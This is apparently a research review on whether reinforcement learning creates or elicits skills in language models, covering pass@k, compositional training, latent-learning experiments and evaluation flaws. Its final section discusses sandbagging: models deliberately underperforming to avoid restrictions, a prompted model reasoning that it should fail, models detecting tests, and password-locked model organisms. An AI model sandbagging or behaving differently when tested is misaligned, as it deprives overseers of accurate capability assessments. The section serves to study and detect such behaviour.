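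Du and colleagues also examined what RL had changed inside a similar model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into often interpretable components. The components that RL strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Strengthening them directly, without RL, raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after RL. Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored format in scoring, so this short training mostly got the model to put its answers where the grading program could find them.

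Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy, scored regardless of format, from 30 to 40.8 percent. Du and colleagues regard this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. But the gain is in single-attempt accuracy, so it could still come from solutions the model had previously found only occasionally.

### New skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model functions that transform a string of letters, for example by reversing or repeating it. The functions had uninformative names such as func_16, so the model had to remember what each one did. The researchers then hid the definitions and used RL to train the model on problems that applied one function to the result of another.

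A blog post with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the researchers added some problems with two functions, the model improved sharply on problems with more functions than it had trained on. Training it to imitate its own correct answers did not have this effect. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a number puzzle, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18, if the model had already learned the basic skills for that puzzle.

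With one function, and to a lesser extent with two, the original model closed the gap as k grew. With three or more, the trained model stayed well ahead. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier pass@k results hold only for tasks where the original model already does well.

A lasting gap doesn't require a completely new skill, because improvements at each step multiply. Suppose a problem has six steps and the original model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,400 attempts, and its pass@100 is 7 percent. If training raises the success rate at each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem in 53 percent of attempts, and its pass@100 is practically 100 percent. The original model would almost catch up after 5,000 attempts, even though the gap at k = 100 can look like a new skill.

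Another possible objection is that the model had already seen similar combinations in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* is less open to this objection because it used an artificial system of symbols, and the researchers knew what the model had trained on. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

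*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, extends the question to agents that search large collections of documents. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, in several rounds. One task was to write reports from biomedical papers. Since a report can be partly right, they measured max@k, the best score among k attempts. This score improved at every k with each round. After three rounds, the trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in 16.

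On a different search task, the researchers sorted questions by whether the original model had succeeded in all, some or none of 16 attempts. After RL, the model could sometimes solve questions it had never solved, and these made up 37.2 percent of the "none" group. The researchers had left these questions out of training, so they took the result as direct evidence of new capabilities.

Luck alone would produce some of this movement. Suppose the original model could solve each of the "none" questions in 3 percent of attempts. A second set of 16 attempts, with no training in between, would solve 39 percent of them at least once. The real figure is probably lower because some of the questions must be much harder, but the analysis reports no second set of attempts to measure this. The max@k results are better evidence because they aren't based on questions selected for the model's poor performance.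 But 16 attempts are few compared with the hundreds that some of Yue and colleagues' models needed to catch up.

### Four more problems out of a hundred

Agents complicate the comparison because they can fail from too few searches as well as too few attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to search for the director's name and then for that person. If it can search only once, trying again won't help unless it already knows one of the answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k, T), the probability of at least one success in k attempts with at most T rounds of search in each.

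They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 search questions. One version learned by RL and another by fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same questions. Each version then had 64 attempts at 300 new problems, with up to five searches per attempt on the search questions:

| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Original | Fine-tuned | After RL | Gained and lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
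| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 and 1 |

On the sequential questions, the original model did slightly better with a single attempt, scoring 36.3 percent against the RL version's 33.5. The RL version moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was widest at 64. This reverses the pattern in Yue and colleagues' tests, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

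The rise from 77 to 81 could easily be noise. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has about a 47 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64, so two sets of 64 attempts by the same model would give different results on that problem about half the time. A dozen such problems would be enough to produce six differences between identical models. If training had changed nothing, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22 percent of the time.

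Combining both kinds of search question makes the evidence stronger. The agent gained ten problems and lost two, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4 percent of the time. But the gains and losses were the same on both kinds of question, which weakens Zhai and colleagues' claim that the expansion is specific to sequential search.

The difference between RL and fine-tuning is clearer. On the sequential questions, the RL version solved nine problems that the fine-tuned version missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned version solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. However, half of the eight-problem difference comes from the fine-tuned version doing worse than the original.

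Zhai and colleagues' explanation is also closer to the view that RL reveals skills than their conclusion suggests. They think RL added few new strategies and mainly shifted the agent towards existing ones that more often led to a correct answer. The original model was fairly likely to produce the trained agent's search queries, but less likely to produce its reasoning about the results. Training seems mainly to have changed how the agent used what it found.

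### Whole solutions and component skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL reveals skills or builds them depends on what the model can do before RL training. Qu proposes measuring whether the model ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each component skill when a tester names the operation and supplies any intermediate result it needs.

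Complete solutions matter because RL needs something to reward. In GRPO, the method used in many of these experiments, a program scores a group of answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 0.001 and groups of eight, only about one group in 125 contains a correct answer. That can still be enough for learning to start, because training on each correct answer makes later ones more likely.

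Qu describes three situations, or regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The model sometimes produces them | Present | Ordinary RL, with gains mostly at small k |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or absent | Present | RL if some attempts succeed; otherwise worked examples or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or absent | At least one missing or unreliable | Training on the missing skills first |

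A model might also produce complete solutions but fail the tests of the component skills. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the tests. For example, the model may have memorised the answers or may be solving the problems in a different way.

On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, while Yuan and colleagues studied a composition problem. Their results can both be right.

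Qu tested the idea on three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. Rotation moves the first digit to the end, and increment adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Rotating 48213 gives 82134, and incrementing that gives 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Qu gave the models different training, then applied the same RL to all of them. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL, in percent:

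| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations, never mixed | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
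| Both operations, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After training on the two operations separately, all three models could perform each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts. RL then did not improve the two Qwen models. After training on only 100 mixed examples, the same models sometimes succeeded, and RL improved them greatly.

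Gemma seemed to be an exception, since RL took it from zero to 47.6 percent without any mixed examples. But Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL. At that rate, a test of 150 problems would show no successes about 64 percent of the time. These rare successes probably got the training started, and the test was too small to detect them reliably.

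Measuring component skills worked less well. The models that had learned rotation and then seen 300 mixed examples almost always failed when Qu asked them for an increment alone, but they used increments correctly within some longer solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that testing component skills improves on predictions made from complete solutions alone. RL helped every model that had produced at least one complete solution in the tests or the training logs, and none of the others.

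Qu's account also helps explain other experiments that seem to conflict. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills through RL mostly failed at problems that needed both. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single functions isn't enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL improved models on chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if they had already seen chains of two. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

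These results may conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues' RL included two-function problems, which the original model could sometimes solve. *Select and Improve* started RL on problems with at least three parts, and a model with no practice at combining them may never have earned a reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar problem: models that went straight into RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3 percent. Models that first had a warm-up on combinations started RL at about 40 percent and reached about 50.

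*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that developers should favour training on tasks that combine skills. Such training also improved the individual skills, whereas practising skills separately was less useful for combining them.

### The free-energy account

Li and Liu had proposed a similar division in May 2026. They started from the formula in which RL multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(reward ÷ β). They call this a free-energy account because the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model has the same mathematical form as free energy in physics. A high-reward answer corresponds to a low-energy state.

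One account describes a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. Basins contain what the model already does reliably, and tails contain what it does rarely but would show over repeated attempts. Behaviours behind barriers can be reached only through a series of unlikely steps. Unsupported behaviours are out of reach without new information, tools or training.

Basins and tails correspond to Qu's amplification regime. The harder cases match less exactly, because Li and Liu ask how a model could reach a solution, while Qu asks whether it has the skills to carry one out. Suppose a solution has six steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. A complete solution takes a million attempts on average. If a program can check each step and let the model retry it, the model needs only about 60 single-step attempts on average. Neither the model's skill at each step nor the final reward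 has changed, but training now has successful solutions to reinforce.

The formula can make a skill look easier to elicit than it is. With β at 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(20), or about 485 million, which would raise a probability of one in a million to 99.8 percent. But training can't strengthen an answer the model never produces, and at 16 attempts per round, a model would need about 62,500 rounds on average to produce that answer once. Some RL also omits the penalty that β represents, as Yue and colleagues did when they compared training methods, so finding successes may be a bigger obstacle than the penalty.

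Li and Liu credit new capabilities to search and interaction rather than to RL itself, but this distinction is hard to maintain over a long training run, because each round changes what the model is likely to try in the next. A model that gets better at combining two functions will more often produce a correct combination of three by chance, which RL can then reward. Each round only strengthens something the model already did occasionally, but after many rounds the model may do things the original would almost never have done.

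### Lucky answers and missing base models

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems their models had solved. The original model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in school mathematics, and for five of the six clear cases from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They saw the same overall pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. Lucky answers therefore probably don't explain their main result.

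Lucky guesses are a bigger concern when k is very large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64 percent. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B using RL with prompts that included a smaller model's wrong attempt at an unrelated problem. Pass@1024 rose from 58.4 to 72.6 percent on the 2025 AIME and from 62.7 to 71.7 percent on the 2026 AIME. Deng presents this as a counterexample to the view that RL only sharpens what a model can already do.

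Language models don't guess every number from 0 to 999 equally often, so the comparison with random guessing doesn't show that these successes were luck. But scores in this range mean little unless someone checks the reasoning. Each year also has only 30 problems, and changing just the prompt's format raised the original model's score on the 2025 problems from 58.4 to 64.2 percent and lowered its score on the 2026 problems from 62.7 to 55.5 percent.

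Failures are also hard to interpret. If a model fails 64 times in a row, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 4.6 percent. Even after 1,024 straight failures, the rate could still be nearly 0.3 percent at the same confidence level, and Gemma's training shows that RL can sometimes use very rare successes.

All these experiments used open models, many of them small, and the training was often fairly short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond its original limits. Longer training gives a model more opportunity to build on its own successes, so these experiments may underestimate what RL adds to the most capable models. Outsiders generally can't check, because companies don't usually release the base versions of their leading closed models. The companies could compare the finished models with copies saved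 before RL began.

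## Repeating Tolman's experiment with language models, 2026

Tolman and Honzik let some rats explore a maze for ten days before putting food in it. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar schedule. One copy of each model trained on its own unscored answers and then went through reinforcement learning with rewards. Another copy received rewards throughout. Most of the models improved during the unrewarded stage, and the copies that went through it generally finished slightly ahead of those rewarded throughout. Xiong and colleagues conclude that language models show latent learning.

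### Training on unscored answers

The experiment used GRPO, which calculates an "advantage" for each answer by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer's advantage is about 1.7 and each of the others' is about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely.

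For the unrewarded stage, Xiong and colleagues set every advantage to 1, so training reinforced whatever the model wrote, right or wrong. They kept the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. In ordinary GRPO, answers that all score zero have no effect on the model.

Reinforcing every answer wouldn't obviously change a model much either. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent. The common answer gets four times as many boosts, but each boost to the rare one has four times the effect, so on average the two effects cancel out.

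Two details of GRPO upset this balance. First, it stops raising the probability of a piece of text once that probability has risen by a set proportion. If the limit is 20 percent, a piece with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while a piece at 90 percent can rise to 100. This favours what the model already tends to write. Second, the formula divides each answer's weight by its length, which works like a small reward for short answers. That alone could raise the score of a model that often rambles until it runs out of space.

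Neither effect gives the model information about which answers are correct. A rat exploring a maze sees new corridors, but these models saw only the questions and their own answers. If they got better at mathematics, they were probably making better use of skills they already had. They were also "Instruct" models, which had already been through post-training.

### Scores with and without rewards

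Xiong and colleagues trained six models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of problems. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Untrained | Unrewarded | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
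| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without rewards, and the two-stage order beat rewards throughout by 0.4 to 3.1 points.

They also trained two image-reading Qwen models to use computers and phones. On ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a screen, the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 62.2 to 71.8 percent without rewards. It reached 79.5 percent with rewards throughout and 79.7 percent with the two-stage order. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 78.4 to 77.3 percent without rewards, but reached 83.7 percent with rewards throughout and 85.5 percent with the two-stage order.

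The two-stage order had a larger advantage on GUI-Odyssey, which requires a sequence of actions. The smaller model got 41.4 percent of steps right, compared with 34.8 percent with rewards throughout, and the larger one got 41.4 percent, compared with 38.3. But on AndroidControl-High, another test of this kind, the larger model's score fell from 56.9 to 50.9 with rewards throughout and to 51.0 with the two-stage order. The rewards were apparently a poor match for that test, so the small difference between the two schedules is hard to interpret.

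### Improvement came too early

Blodgett's unrewarded rats barely improved until they found food, and then their errors dropped sharply. The language models did not show this distinctive sign of latent learning, because they improved before they received any reward. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12.9 points in the unrewarded stage, about 40 percent of what it gained with rewards throughout.

Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats also improved a little, as a defender could point out, but their experiment was convincing because the other rats did so well after a single meal. The equivalent for language models would be an unusually fast improvement in the first few steps of rewarded training. Xiong and colleagues report the best scores from each kind of training, which don't show how quickly the models improved once rewards began.

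An experiment with a different purpose matches Blodgett's result more closely. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same RL to copies of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in its training. Before RL, two copies each scored 3.5 percent on newly generated arithmetic problems. After RL with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. A copy from the end of pretraining started at 2.5 percent but gained 79.5 points on average, while an early copy gained 0.4.

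Pretraining had evidently given the later copies something that their scores did not show. The parallel with Tolman's experiment is still imperfect, because each run had 500 steps of rewarded training, which is enough to teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knows.

### A suspiciously low starting score

Llama-3.1-8B started with a lower average score than the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was lowering its score. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Xiong and colleagues measured 23.0 percent before training and 64.4 percent after the unrewarded stage. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, an online discussion, a member of Meta's Llama team reports 84.5 percent for the same model. vLLM's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* reports 72.9 percent with five worked examples in the prompt and a flexible method of extracting the answers.

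The same thing happened on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Unrewarded training raised the model's score from 18.6 to 26.8 percent, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 36.8 percent without any training. The unrewarded stage therefore seems to have elicited part of a skill that the model already showed under better test conditions, and a better prompt might have elicited more. Rewarded training went further, reaching 88.5 percent on GSM8K and 55.8 percent on MATH-500.

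Papers in this area often report starting scores that are too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers and found that most gave the models much lower scores before RL than official or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model when the starting model was tested properly. Causes of the low starting scores included poor prompts, unsuitable sampling settings and programs that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

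Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of answer format. Many scoring programs look for the final answer in a marked box. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also accepted answers in ordinary text, 82 percent of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics disappeared. On written-out mathematics problems, programs that read the box showed almost no such effect, because the models already boxed nearly all their answers. Format is therefore a more plausible explanation for the results from Xiong and colleagues' Llama models, whose training prompts did not specify a format, than for those from their Qwen models, whose prompts asked for a box.

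### A handful of competition problems

The Qwen results have a different weakness. Two of the six tests are very small: the AIME set has 30 problems and the AMC set, from another American school competition, has 40. Each test counts equally in the average, so one AIME problem moves it by more than half a point. Leaving out these two tests changes the average gains considerably:

| Model | Unrewarded over untrained: all six tests | Larger four | Two-stage over rewarded throughout: all six tests | Larger four |
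|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0 | 9.3 | 0.4 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

For each Qwen model, most of the gain without rewards came from about five competition problems. The average advantage of the two-stage order falls from 1.4 points to 0.5, though the two-stage order still has an advantage in five of the six models.

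Even these smaller gains may be too high. Xiong and colleagues chose the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best average on the same tests used to measure the gains. If the averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 1.5 points higher than a typical one. The untrained model had only one score, so selection could not raise it.

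The two schedules may also have differed in length. The paper lists 500 steps for both unrewarded and rewarded training in mathematics, and doesn't mention matching the totals. If the two-stage models did 500 steps of each, they had twice as much training as the others and probably more checkpoints to choose from.

### Gains from random rewards

Training can raise a model's scores a lot even when the rewards carry no information about correct answers. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss, and its MATH-500 score rose 21.4 points from 49.4 percent. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for matching wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

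Part of the explanation is that the model already had a useful habit of writing Python code in its answers, though it could not run the code. Before training, 65 percent of its answers included code, and it got 60.9 percent of those right, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code as high as 95.6 percent. That shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5 percent, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. When Shao and colleagues removed GRPO's limit on how far probabilities can move, random rewards no longer helped reliably, so the limit had apparently been strengthening the habit.

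An irrelevant prompt could do nearly as well without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one such prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one rival explanation is that the model had memorised the test. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated arithmetic.

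But Mao and colleagues did get large gains from random rewards on new problems in some runs, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment they replaced the training questions with random text and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. The model had no real problems to practise on, so this is good evidence that training without useful rewards can bring out an existing skill.

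Llama's large gains in Xiong and colleagues' experiment also seem odd in light of this research. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards mostly failed to help Llama models, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. The low starting scores could explain the difference, since a model that fails for superficial reasons can improve more from superficial changes.

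However, unscored training can do more than fix a bad starting score. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned them on those solutions without checking whether they worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on a programming test rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's answers raised its score to 43.5 percent at most.

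Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that some points in a program allow several good continuations and others only one. Their training removed unlikely mistakes where only one continuation was right, but kept variety elsewhere. On hard problems, pass@5 rose from 31.1 to 54.1 percent, so the model had not simply narrowed its output to its most likely answers. They got this effect partly by changing the sampling settings to exclude unlikely pieces of text from the training solutions. Xiong and colleagues describe no such filtering.

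### What the proof assumes

Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that unrewarded training improves performance. It assumes that the model writing the answers has already moved in the right direction: compared with a reference model, usually the starting model, the better a piece of text is, the more its probability has risen. Training then gives:

new probability = min((1 + ε) × current probability, τ × reference probability)

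Here ε is GRPO's limit on increases, and τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the start of training, the current and reference models are the same, so the formula leaves every probability unchanged. The proof therefore doesn't explain how improvement begins.

Suppose the reference model chooses the right one of two options 50 percent of the time, the current model chooses it 60 percent of the time, and ε is 0.2. The formula gives 52 percent, which is better than the reference model, consistent with the theorem, but worse than the current model. This contradicts a line of the proof that claims an improvement over the current model as well. If the current model had drifted to 40 percent, the result would be 48 percent, worse than the reference model. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the current model has already shifted towards better answers, so an explanation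 most needs to account for that shift.

### How to run a closer replication

For a closer replication, researchers could invent software with hundreds of screens that no pretraining text describes. The model would explore it and train to predict which screen follows each action, with no reward for reaching any particular screen. The researchers would choose a goal only after this training. They should give different copies of the model different goals, as Spence and Lippitt did when they made some rats hungry and others thirsty, so that a general improvement in using software could not explain the result.

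Four groups of copies would cover the main alternatives:

| Group | Before the goal | After the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reward | Explores the software | Receives rewards |
| Early reward | Receives rewards for reaching the goal | Continues with rewards |
| Never rewarded | Explores the software | Keeps exploring |
| Newcomer | Explores different software for equally long | Receives rewards |

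If the models learn latently, the delayed-reward group should do no better than the newcomers until the goal appears, then pull ahead within a few rewarded steps. To see this, researchers would have to test the models just before the first reward and very often after it. All the groups need the same total amount of training. During exploration, the models also shouldn't judge their own answers and train only on those they accept, as in *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), because that selection works like a reward.

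For mathematics, researchers should start with the best prompt they can find for the untrained model and score every answer with the same flexible program. In at least some runs, they should also remove the formula's bias toward short answers. Testing with many attempts per problem, as in the pass@k studies, would help distinguish a new skill from an old one that has become more reliable.

Researchers should also fix the stopping point in advance and repeat the training many times, because results can vary widely between runs. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, one OLMo-2 checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs with random rewards, but four of those runs produced most of the gain. At other checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change was as low as −11.8 points.

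## Telling hidden skills from withheld ones, 2023–2026

Tolman and Honzik's rats had no reason to run well until they found food, but they had no reason to run badly either. A language model might have a reason to do badly on a hacking test if it can work out that a high score would lead its developers to restrict it, and if its training has left it with goals that a restriction would frustrate. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that such deliberate failure differs from most worries about misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend). Those worries usually concern a model that does a task as well as a trustworthy one would, or better by some measure, whereas a sandbagging model does it worse on purpose.

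The newcomer, the bus rider and the reluctant driver all got lost, but they should respond differently when someone changes the conditions. The same goes for a model:

| What the tester does | Model lacks the skill | Model has had no call to use it | Model withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards success | Little change at first | Quick improvement | Improvement only if the reward outweighs the reason to fail |
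| Gives clearer instructions | Little change | Quick improvement | Perhaps no change |
| Shows a few correct answers | Small gains, mostly in format | Quick improvement | Perhaps no change |
| Trains the model on correct answers | Slow improvement | Quick improvement | Quick improvement, unless the model resists |
| Makes success costly | No change | No change | Lower score |

Training is the most useful of these for finding out whether a model has a skill, but it doesn't explain why the model hadn't shown it, since an unused skill and a withheld one should both appear quickly with training. Changing the stakes can help explain this. Spence and Lippitt made some rats hungry and others thirsty. A tester could similarly tell one copy of a model that a high score will lead to restrictions, and another copy that a low score will. If the first copy does much worse, the model must have at least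 the skill that the second copy shows. A tester can conclude little from equal scores, because the model may not believe the tester or may have no stake in the outcome.

### Models with a reason to fail

Teun van der Weij and colleagues made the first systematic study of sandbagging in language models in 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming models with the old search for language in apes, describes one of their experiments. Van der Weij's team told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model then got wrong some questions that it answered correctly under ordinary instructions.

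This established that a model can fail selectively when told to. Another experiment, which *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes, came closer to the case that worries people because nobody told the model to fail. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it had without that warning, and its written reasoning said that it needed to underperform. But the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat to it, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would find such a reason by itself.

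There is little evidence that models withhold skills without being prompted to. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had studied more than 30 leading systems over two years, covered the question in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence yet of models attempting it spontaneously. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful sandbagging doesn't leave an obvious trace and the models described in the report are no longer the most capable.

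### Recognising a test

To withhold a skill only from testers, a model has to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Models increasingly seem able to do this, or at least to suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an audit of the model's behaviour. *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, reports that in about 29 percent of the audit's transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again describes significant rates of test recognition, which the models did not always put into words. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

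The wording of a model's answers can affect how often it is counted as recognizing a test. Mythos Preview commented about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6 that it was being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the same summary, Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and a change in how the model phrased them than to a large change in its reasoning. The clear cases mostly came from scenarios that revealed they were tests, such as one that told the model it was being assessed for sandbagging.

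OpenAI reports the same problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily try to fail it. Most of this evidence also concerns tests of behaviour rather than skill, and a model that suspects its behaviour is being tested has reason to behave well. But testers can no longer argue, as they could a few years ago, that models are too poor at recognising tests to sandbag only when tested.

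### Skills behind a password

Nobody knows which ordinary models sandbag, if any do, so researchers have built models that underperform by design. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, and could use the password to check how much they had missed.

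Their definition of a hidden capability excludes prompts that supply the ability they are meant to reveal. A prompt can ask a model to translate French like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary may supply that ability.

They tried several ways of unlocking the models:

| Method | How much it recovered |
|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Nothing on mathematics or multiple-choice questions |
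| Fine-tuning on good answers | Most of the skill, often from one example when answers were long; a few hundred for multiple choice |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | More than the weaker model's own score, but often far less than the full skill |
| Reinforcement learning | Most of the skill in programming and in criticising programs, if the locked model started well enough |

The number of examples fits the information-based account of elicitation. A four-option answer carries at most 2 bits, and a model can memorise it. A long solution gives the model much more information about which of its two ways of answering the tester wants. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective at unlocking others.

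Reinforcement learning was limited because it needs some successes to reward, a problem Qu later described. In the method that worked best, the model wrote 640 solutions per round for 50 rounds, 32,000 in all, and trained on the 64 best from each round. This recovered little mathematical skill when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, and nothing when the locked model produced random text.

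Good demonstrations will be hard to find for skills beyond those of human experts. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on middling demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning often worked in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. Emil Ryd and others built on this kind of weak supervision in 2026. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes their method as fine-tuning on weak demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. All such methods assume that the model does not resist the training.

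### *The Elicitation Game*

Hofstätter and colleagues added a harder case by building some models with circuit breaking, which changes a model's internal activity much more widely than an ordinary password lock does. They found that on multiple-choice questions, prompts could bring out the skill in both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, could not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. They also found that combining methods helped, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it.

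A later study built models in the same way and compared more methods. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, used a base version and an instruction-trained version of Mistral. These are the percentages of correct answers, without the password:

| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
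|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
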